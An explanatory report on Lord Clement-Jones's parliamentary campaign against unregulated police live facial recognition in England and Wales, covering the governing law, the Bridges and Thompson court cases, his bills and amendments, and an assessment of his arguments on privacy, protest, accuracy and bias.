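# Lord Clement-Jones's opposition to unregulated live facial recognition

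## What is live facial recognition, and what law governs its use by British police?

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that scans the faces of people passing a camera and immediately compares them with a watchlist, a set of images police load for each deployment. Police in England and Wales have used it on streets and at public events for about ten years. No Act of Parliament mentions it by name. In November 2026, ministers promised a specific law in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), but until Parliament passes one, police rely on older powers, general statutes and guidance.

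Lord Clement-Jones, who has argued for years that this mixture is not good enough, is a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. He has spoken there for his party on science and technology, and he chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2018. Because he holds no government office, he can mainly make ministers defend their positions on the record. He can also propose amendments, introduce a bill and move a motion regretting a government action. But a peer's bill usually fails for lack of time in the House of Commons, where the government controls most of the timetable, and MPs can reject Lords amendments. A regret motion has no legal effect even if it passes.

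### From watchlist to arrest

The judges in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British case on the subject, described LFR (which they called automated facial recognition, or AFR) in six stages:

1. Police compile a watchlist, mainly from custody photographs, and the software turns each face on it into a set of numerical values.
2. A camera on a van, pole or post films people as they walk through its field of view.
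3. The software detects the faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. It extracts the features of each face into a biometric template, a set of measurements unique to that image.
5. It compares that template with the ones on the watchlist.
6. It gives each comparison a similarity score, and produces an alert if the score reaches a fixed threshold.

If police set the threshold low, the software produces more false alerts, in which the person flagged is not the one on the watchlist, but if they set it high, it misses more wanted people. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but most systems let the user change it, so an accuracy figure for LFR means little without the threshold used.

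Police officers check an alert before deciding whether to act on it. In the South Wales system, the operator, a police officer, compared the two images and took no further action if they seemed to show different people. Otherwise the operator could notify officers nearby, who might speak to the person, search them or arrest them under ordinary police powers. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the same arrangement today, in which the officer on the ground decides what to do and needs their own reasonable grounds for an arrest.

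The system immediately and automatically deletes the face image and biometric template of anyone who does not trigger an alert. South Wales Police kept images for up to 24 hours if they had triggered an alert. The force kept match reports and the ordinary CCTV footage from the same cameras for 31 days, including footage of people who had not triggered an alert.

Retrospective facial recognition uses the same kind of matching but starts from a stored image. After the event, an investigator compares a picture of somebody, perhaps a still from a shop's CCTV, with a database of people police have arrested before. Police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Gikay (2023) identifies speed and scale as distinguishing features of the live version. Officers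 may have to decide quickly whether to stop someone, so they could stop the wrong person, and the cameras can scan thousands of faces in a public place. A retrospective search begins with one person police want to identify, whereas almost everyone LFR scans is of no interest to them.

### The law that police rely on

The power to use LFR comes from the common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. It allows police to obtain and store information to keep order and to prevent and detect crime. By the time *Bridges* reached the Court of Appeal, both sides accepted that this power covered LFR. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 supports the use of custody photographs on watchlists. Most of the remaining law limits how police may use the power.

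| Source | Does it mention facial recognition? | Its hold on the police |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | No | Supplies the power, though not for intrusive methods such as entering private property |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | No | Binding: police must respect private life, and a court can declare a deployment unlawful |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | Not by name, but its definition of biometric data includes facial images | Binding: police may process such data to identify people only where "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, and need a suitable policy document |
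| Equality Act 2010 | No | Binding: forces must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination (the public sector equality duty) |
| Surveillance Camera Code | Yes, briefly | Chief officers must have regard to it, but a breach does not by itself make anyone liable |
| College of Policing guidance | Yes, throughout | Not statutory, though the Home Office states that forces "must follow" it |

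The statutes that bind police most strongly do not mention live facial recognition, which is named only in two documents that bind them least. Much of Lord Clement-Jones's case rests on this mismatch. In a Lords debate on 2 February 2022, he counted four "passing references" to facial recognition in the Surveillance Camera Code and none in any UK statute (Hansard, 2022).

The Code has some legal force. The Home Secretary issues it under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 after both Houses of Parliament have approved it, and a court may take into account a police force's failure to have regard to it. Under the 2013 version, police had to justify any use of facial recognition, keep it proportionate and involve a human before making a decision against someone. But the commissioner who promotes the Code cannot enforce it. A different regulator, the Information Commissioner, enforces data protection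 law.

The Home Office's consultation paper *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) calls the current legal arrangement a "patchwork". According to the paper, a resident of Croydon in south London who wanted to understand the basis for LFR on the local high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policies and impact assessments. The Home Office still maintains that a legal basis exists.

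Covert surveillance, including covert use of LFR, falls under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which has its own system of authorisation. Police announce LFR deployments with signs and social media posts, so these count as overt, and no judge or anyone else outside the police has to approve them.

### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the first legal challenge to police use of LFR in Britain, with support from the campaign group Liberty. South Wales Police had deployed the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. His claim covered two of those deployments and the force's continuing use of LFR.

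The first was on 21 December 2017, when the force parked a marked van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, from 8am to 4pm. Its watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. Bridges said he saw no sign before passing within about ten feet of the van.

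On 27 March 2018 the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges had joined a protest. One watchlist covered people arrested at the event a year earlier. The system correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at that earlier event, and police took no further action. Bridges was not on any watchlist. Because the system deletes unmatched faces, nobody could check whether it had scanned his, but the force accepted for practical reasons that it had recorded his image.

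The Divisional Court rejected his whole claim in September 2019. On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

His main success concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public body may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". The relevant rules can include published police policies as well as statutes, but people must be able to find them and foresee how they work. The rules must also not let officials do more or less as they please, and they must be more precise when the measure is more intrusive. The judges rejected South Wales Police's comparison of LFR with taking photographs or using CCTV, because LFR was new, worked automatically, processed sensitive data, and captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. They considered it less intrusive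 than storing DNA and fingerprints, but more intrusive than keeping written notes on a man who attended public protests.

The force's rules failed that standard on what the judges called the "who" and "where" questions. One force document allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could only point to a description of the many kinds of event where it had already used LFR. No rule limited the cameras to places where officers had reason to expect someone on the watchlist. The judges also considered automatic deletion crucial, and wanted it to be a requirement of an adequate legal framework, not just a description in a policy document.

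They did not say that Parliament had to pass an Act. They left open whether the missing rules belonged in the national Code or in each force's own policies, though they thought amending the Code might help with consistency. They also addressed only local use in South Wales, and declined to consider what would follow if police connected LFR to the country's wider CCTV network.

The second successful ground followed from the first. Data protection law requires police to assess the risks of this kind of processing in advance. South Wales Police had written its assessment on the assumption that LFR did not infringe Article 8. Because LFR did infringe it, the force had not properly assessed the risks to the people scanned or the measures needed to address them.

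Bridges also won on the equality ground, without proving that the software was biased. The public sector equality duty requires a force to take reasonable steps to find out whether a policy might discriminate, and South Wales Police had never done so. The manufacturer, citing commercial confidentiality, would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the software. The judges held that this might be understandable but did not excuse the force from its own duty. Having an officer check every alert did not satisfy the duty either, since people also make mistakes in identifying strangers.

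One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts by sex and ethnicity and seen no bias. The judges found this insufficient because he did not know the make-up of the much larger crowd that had passed the cameras without an alert. The system had deleted that crowd's data as a safeguard for passers-by, so the force could not use live deployments to check for bias in this way and would have needed separate tests.

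Bridges lost his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, meaning that their benefits did not justify the intrusion. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and that the number of other people affected did not give it more weight. This gives police some support, but the judges did not find that LFR is proportionate in general. They had already found the interference unlawful, so they did not need to decide the point. They also stressed that Bridges had complained about two particular deployments, and accepted that in a challenge to a general policy it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone. His other unsuccessful ground concerned a policy document under the Data Protection Act 2018, an Act that was not yet in force at the time of either deployment.

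The Court of Appeal granted a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, but it imposed no ban. The force told the court that it would not appeal.

The government then revised the Surveillance Camera Code with effect from January 2022, and two months later the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance on LFR. The College's *Live facial recognition* addresses both of the gaps that the judges had found, which concerned watchlists and camera locations. In its more detailed *Watchlist* (2022), the College says that an authorising officer "should" approve the criteria for each list, and that forces "should" tie the list to a particular operation or policing objective and review it before every deployment. The authorising officer works for the police, and in a Lords exchange of 1 July 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Counterterrorism*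 (2026), one peer objected that police needed only a superintendent's approval, whether for a high street or for a counterterrorism operation.

### How widely police use it now

Counts of the forces involved differ. The Home Office's consultation paper of December 2025 gave ten, while its factsheet, published the same day, gave thirteen. The factsheet is probably more reliable because it names the forces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, a later count by a civil liberties group, lists fourteen. It adds Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley to the official list but omits Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Together, the two lists name sixteen of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. Some of those may have used LFR only once or twice, or with a borrowed van.

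Biometric Update's *UK rolls out more live facial recognition* reported that the government supplied ten vans to seven forces in August 2025. A minister told the Lords in July 2026 that the government was spending over £11 million on 40 more units, and in November the Home Office described an £11 million investment as tripling the number of vans available. The two statements are consistent if police had about twenty vans beforehand, but neither gives the number currently in use.

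Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, tested a newer development, fixed cameras, in Croydon. Officers attached the cameras to street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with colleagues nearby to stop anyone who matched. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That six-month total is close to the number of faces South Wales Police may have scanned in all of 2017 and 2018, around 500,000. The Metropolitan Police planned to bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho, whose streets are among the busiest in the country, by the end of 2026.

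## What has Lord Clement-Jones asked Parliament to do?

Lord Clement-Jones first asked Parliament to stop all use of LFR in public places until a review was complete. By 2026 he was asking for a law that would let police use it for a short list of purposes, with a judge's approval. He has introduced a bill, moved a regret motion, asked an oral question and given several speeches, but none of these has changed the law.

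### The 2020 bill

Clement-Jones's own select committee had recommended a set of ethical principles for AI and expected voluntary compliance to be enough in most cases. In *AI technology urgently needs proper regulation beyond a voluntary ethics code*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, he treated LFR as an exception that needed proper regulation at once. He must have written it in early 2020, since he refers to reports from 2019 as last year's and says he has "now tabled" a bill that dates from 4 February 2020.

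The Metropolitan Police had just announced that it would adopt LFR widely. A minister had also listed the kinds of people who could go on a watchlist, and Clement-Jones found it "chilling" that the government had already decided this on its own. Some categories were fairly definite, such as people wanted on warrants. Another covered anyone whose presence at an event "causes particular concern", which is about as open-ended as the South Wales wording that the Court of Appeal criticised six months later.

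His bill would have prohibited automated facial recognition in public places and provided for a review of its use, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Facial Recognition Technology (Moratorium and Review) Bill [HL]* (2020). The long title, which is the formal statement of a bill's purpose, does not mention the police, so the ban would apparently have covered shops and other private users too. In the article, Clement-Jones set out what the review would have to examine at a minimum:

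- the implications for equality and human rights
- the implications for data protection
- the quality and accuracy of the technology
- whether the existing rules adequately governed how users process facial data and share it with each other

The review would also have to recommend how to deal with any problems it found. Parliament would debate "if or when" anyone should use the technology only after the review. Clement-Jones left open both an "absolute restriction" and permission for certain uses with privacy safeguards, impact assessments and audits, so even in 2020 he was not committed to a permanent ban.

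Parliament published no version of the bill after the first one, and it lapsed when the session ended in 2021.

### The regret motion and after

The government revised the Surveillance Camera Code in response to the Bridges judgment, and Clement-Jones tabled a regret motion on the revised Code. The Lords debated the motion on 2 February 2022. The motion's grounds, as recorded in Hansard, were that the Code was not "a legitimate legal or ethical framework" for police use of facial recognition and that it was incompatible with human rights requirements. Clement-Jones told peers that the technology "has no place on our streets" and repeated his call for a moratorium. He also asked for a "root and branch" review of surveillance cameras, covering their effects on rights, the scale of surveillance in Britain and the rules needed to govern it.

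Four other peers spoke before the minister, and all of them wanted something better than the Code. Lord Alton of Liverpool came closest to Clement-Jones's position. He doubted that police needed the technology at all and supported the 2020 bill. Lord Anderson of Ipswich, who wrote a 2015 report on the surveillance powers of the intelligence agencies, thought facial recognition was as unstoppable as the steam engine had been. He wanted a "democratic licence to operate" and a much more detailed code, but said he would have worded the motion more mildly. Baroness Falkner of Margravine, then chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, was relieved that Clement-Jones had secured the debate, but her commission took no clear position on whether the Code was lawful. Lord Rosser, for Labour, renewed his party's call for a detailed review, which would consider, among other things, how senior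 an officer must be to approve a deployment.

The minister, Baroness Williams of Trafford, argued that the existing legal framework was comprehensive and that the coming College of Policing guidance would add the detail the court had called for. But when Lord Rosser asked who decided on a deployment, she did not know what rank was required. She later reported from a note that it was "at constable level".

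Clement-Jones withdrew the motion without a vote. He described it as a "marker" and acknowledged that not every speaker would go as far as a moratorium, though all of them wanted a review. He lost little by withdrawing it, since the motion would not have changed the law even if it had passed.

On 4 April 2022 he asked the government for its assessment of the new College of Policing guidance. He said the guidance gave police "carte blanche" and could put innocent victims and witnesses on watchlists, and he again asked for a moratorium pending a review. Baroness Williams replied, "I disagree with everything that the noble Lord has said."

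He had more support on 28 November 2022, when peers debated a report on new technologies in the justice system by the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee. His speech is in *Technology Rules* (2022) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reprints Hansard. The committee had recommended an Act setting out general principles, with detailed regulations under it, a single national regulator, minimum scientific standards, and local or regional ethics committees with a statutory basis. Clement-Jones welcomed all this. The committee had not recommended a moratorium, but he agreed with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, that one was "a vital first step".

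In 2020 he wanted LFR banned while a review helped Parliament decide whether to allow it at all. In November 2022 he still wanted a review, but he spoke of pausing LFR "while a proper regulatory framework is put in place", which more or less assumes that police would use it again afterwards.

### The 2026 amendments

The government's Crime and Policing Bill gave him a better chance of changing the law than another bill of his own. At second reading (the first general debate on a bill) on 16 October 2025, he opposed police use of LFR in public spaces "without a statutory framework". Parallel Parliament's *All 17 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26* (2026) shows him asking for a judicial warrant for deployments, a statutory code of practice and an independent oversight body, but not a moratorium.

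He and Baroness Doocey, who led for the Liberal Democrats on policing, turned these demands into two amendments to the bill. They proposed both at Committee stage on 15 January 2026 and again at Report stage on 9 March.

Baroness Doocey moved the amendment on protests, numbered 379 in Committee and 374 on Report. Under the Public Order Act 1986, a senior officer can impose conditions on a march or an assembly. The amendment would have required the officer to confirm first that LFR would not be in use, unless both Houses had approved a new statutory code for it. Clement-Jones told peers that this would prohibit LFR "during public assemblies or processions", but it applied only when police imposed conditions. They could still have used LFR at a march without conditions. The 2018 Cardiff protest where Edward Bridges encountered LFR would have been covered only if South Wales Police had imposed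 conditions on it.

Clement-Jones tabled the more ambitious amendment himself. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, the list of amendments for Committee, gives the full text of number 471, which Baroness Doocey, Lord Strasburger and Baroness Fox of Buckley also signed. It would have banned live facial recognition by "any public or private authorities" unless "one or more" of these conditions applied:

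1. The purpose is to prevent, detect or investigate serious crime, as the Serious Crime Act 2007 defines it.
2. A judge has authorised the deployment in advance, specifying its scope, duration and purpose.
3. Its use is a necessary and proportionate way to stop a serious, immediate danger to the public, for instance a terrorist attack.
4. The purpose is to find missing people or vulnerable people at risk.

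The words "one or more" make the judge's approval optional. A force looking for serious criminals could have set up its cameras without going to court, and a judge could have approved a deployment aimed at lesser offences. Yet the explanatory note beneath the clause states that it "requires prior judicial approval", and Clement-Jones argued in January that "only the courts should authorise its deployment in individual cases". He had not corrected the mismatch two months later, when UK Parliament published almost identical wording as Amendment 430 for the Report stage. In March he told peers that the clause would prohibit LFR unless it was both for investigating serious crime and approved by a judge.

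To match his speeches, the clause needed to require a judge's approval every time and treat the other three conditions as the permitted purposes. Even as drafted, it would have restricted police quite a lot. When South Wales Police used live facial recognition on Queen Street in 2017, its watchlists held one person suspected of a serious crime and 918 others. The force could have relied on the first condition to look for that one person, but it would probably have needed a judge's approval to look for most of the others.

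The clause also required public authorities to publish a data protection impact assessment before each deployment, keep public records of deployments and normally tell the public about them. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament every year. Using LFR for "mass surveillance, profiling, or automated decision-making without human oversight" would have become a criminal offence, punishable by a fine for an organisation and possibly by prison for an individual. The clause did not define mass surveillance, and in his March speech Clement-Jones used "automated mass surveillance" to describe what police were already doing with LFR. If the term is read that way, the offence might cover deployments that the four conditions allow.

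### Delay, other public bodies and the consultation

Lord Cameron of Lochiel, speaking for the Conservatives in January, objected mainly to involving a judge. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reprints his argument that police need to send LFR quickly to violent disorder or places with a lot of knife crime, where "delay can mean failure". This objection mostly fails against 471 as worded, because the judge was optional and police could have relied instead on the conditions for serious crime and imminent threats. If Clement-Jones had redrafted the clause to require a judge, as he intended, he would have needed a procedure for emergencies.

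One peer had already suggested something similar. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer said existing commissioners could approve the use of LFR beforehand or afterwards, depending on the urgency. The speaker was evidently Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, because Clement-Jones replied to him about the speaker's other point, that this bill was not the right opportunity. Delay is also a smaller problem than Lord Cameron implied, because a force with time to prepare a deployment would usually have time to ask a judge. Police normally announce deployments in advance, and the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, told peers in March that each one needs a defined objective, supporting intelligence and its own watchlist.

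Lord Cameron also thought it made little sense to accept LFR in principle and then confine it to a few purposes. Clement-Jones gave his best answer in March, when he argued that if police need a warrant to enter one home, they should need a judge's approval to scan tens of thousands of people in a public square. Parliament accepts house searches but limits them, so it could accept LFR without letting police choose the purposes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the same bill would let police enter premises without a warrant to recover stolen goods they had tracked electronically. He had wanted more safeguards on that power too, including a code of practice and independent handling of complaints about the service police's use of it.

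Lord Blencathra, a Conservative, complained instead that 471 would extend facial recognition to "hundreds and hundreds" of public authorities besides the police. Clement-Jones replied that judicial oversight ought to reassure him, and that peers could argue separately about whether bodies other than the police should have the technology. He could have answered more simply that the clause was a ban with exceptions and gave nobody a new power to use LFR. Still, the worry had some basis, because a council could have cited the exceptions as a sign that Parliament approved. Lord Blencathra preferred to have a senior police officer approve the use of LFR. Clement-Jones objected that such an officer has a conflict of interest because the police also make the operational decisions.

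Ministers defended the existing law less firmly than Baroness Williams had in 2022. In January, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson said he agreed with the "basic principle" of the protest amendment, 379, and Baroness Doocey replied that she would like that in writing. He thought amendment 471 went much further and asked peers to wait for the government's consultation on a new legal framework, and Baroness Doocey withdrew 379.

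The consultation had closed by the time of the Report debate. In Parallel Parliament's *Report (4th Day) (Continued)* (2026), Lord Hanson promised a response by the summer but would not say when a bill might follow. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, warned that settling the matter "piecemeal" could produce an incomplete or inconsistent framework. That was a reasonable objection to Amendment 430, which would have written permanent rules before the government had published its own. It was much weaker against Amendment 374, which left the code's content entirely open and would have stopped restricting police once Parliament approved a code. Baroness Doocey had complained in January that, by the Home Office's estimate, any new law would take about two years to pass.

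The protest amendment had some support from outside the party. Lord Pannick, a crossbencher, advised the government to produce a statutory code. Baroness Lawlor, a Conservative, backed both amendments against her own front bench. Baroness Doocey nevertheless withdrew amendment 374. Peers debated amendment 430 at the same time but did not vote on it, and it did not become law.

The same day, Baroness Doocey forced a vote on a related amendment, which would have stopped police using driver licensing information for facial recognition searches, and lost by 40 votes to 123. UK Parliament lists 38 Liberal Democrats among the 40. The result suggests the party had little chance of winning a vote on LFR either, with both the government and the Conservative front bench against it. The bill completed its Lords stages on 25 March, according to the House of Commons Library (2026).

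### From a moratorium to conditions

Clement-Jones said in 2022 that LFR had no place on British streets. In January 2026 he called it "a useful technology", and in March he wanted it to be "a targeted tool used under the rule of law". His position changed less than his wording, because the 2022 remark was stronger than the policy he was proposing. His 2020 article had accepted that Parliament might permit certain uses, and in the 2022 speech he asked for a moratorium and a review, which would have been pointless if he had already made up his mind. At the end of that debate he described accuracy and bias as "in a sense" a secondary issue and the lack of a proper legal framework as the crucial one, a view he has held throughout.

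His interim demands did change considerably. The 2020 bill would have switched off every facial recognition camera in public places until a review was complete. Under Amendment 430, police could have continued using LFR against serious crime without interruption. Only the protest amendment kept any part of the moratorium, and it applied to a small share of deployments.

He did not explain the change in either of his 2026 speeches on the amendments. It may have been tactical. By then several forces were using LFR routinely and ministers had accepted the need for a new framework, so he probably stood to gain more by arguing about its terms than by asking again for a pause that ministers in three governments had declined.

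## Why does he object, and do his arguments hold?

Clement-Jones changed his demands between 2020 and 2026, but his objections stayed much the same. He says live facial recognition lacks a proper legal basis, invades the privacy of everyone it scans, deters people from protesting, and makes mistakes that affect some groups more than others. The arguments about law and privacy matter most to his case, because they would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

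### Is there a "legislative void"?

He told peers on 15 January 2026 that LFR operates "effectively, in a legislative void", with police forces "writing their own rules as they go", according to UK Parliament's record of the debate. Baroness Williams had given the government's answer in the regret debate of February 2022. She said that the judges in *Bridges* had found a "sufficient legislative framework", but that police had too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went, according to Hansard.

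Baroness Williams was right that police have a legal power to use LFR, but she understated the problem of police discretion, which was why South Wales Police lost on privacy grounds.

Clement-Jones was right that no Act deals with LFR. But he went too far in January 2026, when he said the Court of Appeal's ruling had made the need for a judge's approval "absolutely clear". The court had not required an Act, let alone a judge's approval.

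Lord Pannick, a barrister, raised the legal concern more carefully in a debate on 9 March 2026, reprinted by Westminster Brief. Human rights law requires any restriction on protest to be "prescribed by law" as well as necessary and proportionate. He thought police exercising "a pure discretion", without statutory guidance or a code, might well fail that test.

The High Court answered much of this point six weeks later. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had sued the Metropolitan Police in May 2024. The force then reviewed its LFR policy and replaced it that September. The two sides settled the claim about the old policy, with a payment to Thompson, and the claimants challenged the new one. The judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police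 for the Metropolis*.

Under the new policy, the Metropolitan Police may use LFR in three situations:

- at a crime hotspot, or a place where missing people are likely to be
- to protect critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat
- where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist will be at a particular place

A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that part of London. The policy also lists who can go on each kind of watchlist, and an authorising officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate.

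The claimants argued that police could still choose almost any busy place in the city. Their expert first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85% of London, then 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The force's analysts put the usable parts of hotspots at 7.6%. Holgate and Farbey found the expert's percentages unhelpful, because a rule can cover a large area without letting officers act on a whim. They concluded that the policy was clear enough to count as law.

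This makes it hard to argue that LFR is unlawful without a statute. A force's own detailed policy can be enough, unless a higher court rules otherwise. Carlo said in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* that the claimants would appeal.

But the case somewhat supports Clement-Jones's argument that Parliament should decide. The Metropolitan Police defined hotspots as the top quarter of areas. It could have chosen the top tenth, which would have ruled out much of London. The judges treated the choice as a policy matter that nobody had challenged, and Parliament has never voted on it. The force rewrote its rules in 2024 on its own authority and could do so again.

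The ruling is also narrow. It covers one force's policy, and Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the way the claimants framed their case left significant questions unanswered. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of LFR.

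### Privacy and the presumption of innocence

Clement-Jones says that LFR turns public spaces into "biometric checkpoints" and abandons the presumption of innocence by treating every citizen as a suspect "in a permanent digital line-up". The claim about the presumption of innocence is wrong if taken literally, because the presumption is the rule that prosecutors must prove guilt at a criminal trial, and LFR does not change it. His broader point is that police normally need some reason to take an interest in a person, whereas LFR checks everybody to see whether there is one.

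Ministers reply that unmatched faces are deleted instantly and that an officer checks each alert. In London, the software also blurs unmatched faces on the officers' screens. Clement-Jones had already said in 2022 that neither deletion nor better accuracy could answer the privacy objection.

His reasoning is sound, though limited in scope. By the time the system deletes a template, it has already measured the face and compared it with the watchlist. Deletion prevents later misuse but does not undo the check. Better accuracy reduces mistaken stops, but a perfect system would still scan everyone. Similarly, police who opened every bag on a high street would be searching everyone, however quickly they returned the bags and however good they were at spotting knives.

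How much this intrusion matters is less clear. Clement-Jones described LFR in 2022 as "checking the identity" of every person in range, but for someone who is not on the watchlist, the system finds only that they don't match, not their name. The Court of Appeal thought the effect on such a person was negligible. Holgate and Farbey added that police do not direct the intrusion at passers-by, since they have no interest in them.

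A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The cameras processed the faces of 1,707,194 people, about 13,000 per deployment. The average watchlist held 15,537 people, of whom police identified 0.06% on average, or roughly nine. Police therefore scanned about 1,400 people for each one they identified.

Whether that is a fair exchange depends on whether very small intrusions add up. The judges in *Bridges* declined to add them up in one man's claim, but Parliament would be setting a policy for everyone. Even under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate when it affects more people.

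The promise of deletion also depends on police keeping it. Baroness Doocey told peers in March that when she toured London's police stations as a member of the old Metropolitan Police Authority, almost 60% had not followed the rules for storing and destroying samples. Software that deletes automatically should be more reliable than staff handling physical samples, but she reasonably asked for some way of checking.

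Human judgement is a weaker safeguard than ministers suggest. It can prevent a wrongful arrest but still leave an innocent person having to prove who they are, as happened to Thompson. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, LFR matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He eventually satisfied them with a passport photograph on his phone. Under the current policy, an alert alone should not justify an arrest, but the "general expectation" is still that officers will approach the person once they have checked the alert.

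### Does it keep people away from protests?

Clement-Jones argues that people will avoid demonstrations if they expect police to scan their faces. Lord Cameron replied in January that if LFR is a legitimate policing tool, it is hard to justify extra rules for protests alone. A fairly good answer is that human rights law gives separate protection to expression and assembly. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges in Thompson's case accepted that LFR may engage those rights. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, thinks police need a stronger justification to use LFR at protests than elsewhere.

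The judges noted that London's policy already requires officers to consider whether LFR would deter people from lawful protest. The policy still leaves the decision with the force policing the protest, which is much of what Clement-Jones objects to.

His evidence that LFR deters people from attending protests is thinner. In March 2026 he said that "up to 38% of young Londoners" would stay away from protests or public events if they knew police were using it. Earlier in the same sentence he cited the Ada Lovelace Institute for the finding that nearly a third of the public are uncomfortable with police use, so he seemed to credit the institute with both figures.

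The 38% figure more likely comes from a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the Mayor. A later academic study, *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, explains that the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about facial recognition across all sectors, including schools and workplaces, while the panel asked only about criminal justice. The panel's survey also covered only Londoners. The panel had commissioned it by the time the Mayor of London published *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018), and released its final report the following May.

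The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) reports results from a weighted sample of more than 1,000 Londoners. It does not give the 38% figure or the wording of any question about staying away, so attributing the figure to this survey remains an inference. The results it does give are more favourable to police. More than 57% found police use of the software acceptable, rising to about 83% for finding serious offenders, and half thought it would make them feel safer. More than a third were concerned about privacy.

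If this is the source, Clement-Jones was quoting survey answers at least seven years old, from before the Metropolitan Police moved from trials to regular use in January 2020. Young people would have made up only part of the sample, and with 150 of them, for instance, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. People who tell a survey they would stay away may still turn up.

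Newer surveys do not settle the question. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over online in January 2025. Respondents came from a panel recruited by address, so the survey is a good guide to opinion across England and Wales, but it would have included few young Londoners. In a 2026 Opinium poll, reported in EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout*, 70% of Londoners supported police use of facial recognition, while two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly. Most people rarely go to protests, so the technology could have broad support and still deter people from attending them.

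There is at least one example of actual behaviour. Carlo told the High Court that she had decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after police announced they would use LFR there. She is a committed campaigner against the technology, so her decision is weak evidence of how many others would do the same.

### Errors and bias

In January 2026 Clement-Jones said the Metropolitan Police's own data showed a false alert rate "requiring officers to make numerous stops of innocent people". The recent figures do not support this claim. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 the force recorded 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases officers did not approach the person. A 2026 London Assembly motion also gives 12 false alerts for the whole of 2025, from more than three million faces, or about one for every 250,000, with no false arrests.

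Accuracy figures need care, though, because the same mistakes can look tiny or fairly large depending on what they are divided by. From 1 January to 10 September 2024, the force had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of all alerts were false. At those rates, a million faces would produce:

- about 30 false alerts
- about 1,420 alerts altogether
- an error rate of 0.003% per face scanned
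- an error rate of 2.1% per alert, or about one in 48

The second rate is 700 times the first, and both are correct. A shopper wondering whether LFR will flag them by mistake should look at the rate per face. An officer about to approach somebody needs the rate per alert, since most of the million people never triggered an alert. Neither rate includes the wanted people the system missed.

Errors fell after the force raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. None of the 453 alerts between 11 September and the end of that year was false.

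As evidence of bias, Clement-Jones cited "2020 testing" by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which he said had found significant variation between demographic groups. In March 2023, the laboratory completed the study that the Metropolitan Police relies on. It ran the force's software in a test environment, using footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, the false alert rate was 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 with one of 10,000. According to the force's witness in Thompson's case, the study found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. The claimants did not dispute this, though nobody referred the judges to the study's text. Clement-Jones may have had an earlier test in mind, but he should not have cited it without mentioning the later one.

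The 2023 result is reassuring but limited. False alerts are so rare that a test could easily miss a real difference between groups, and 12 cases in a year are too few to measure such a difference in live use. The result is also weak evidence about a force that uses different software or a lower threshold.

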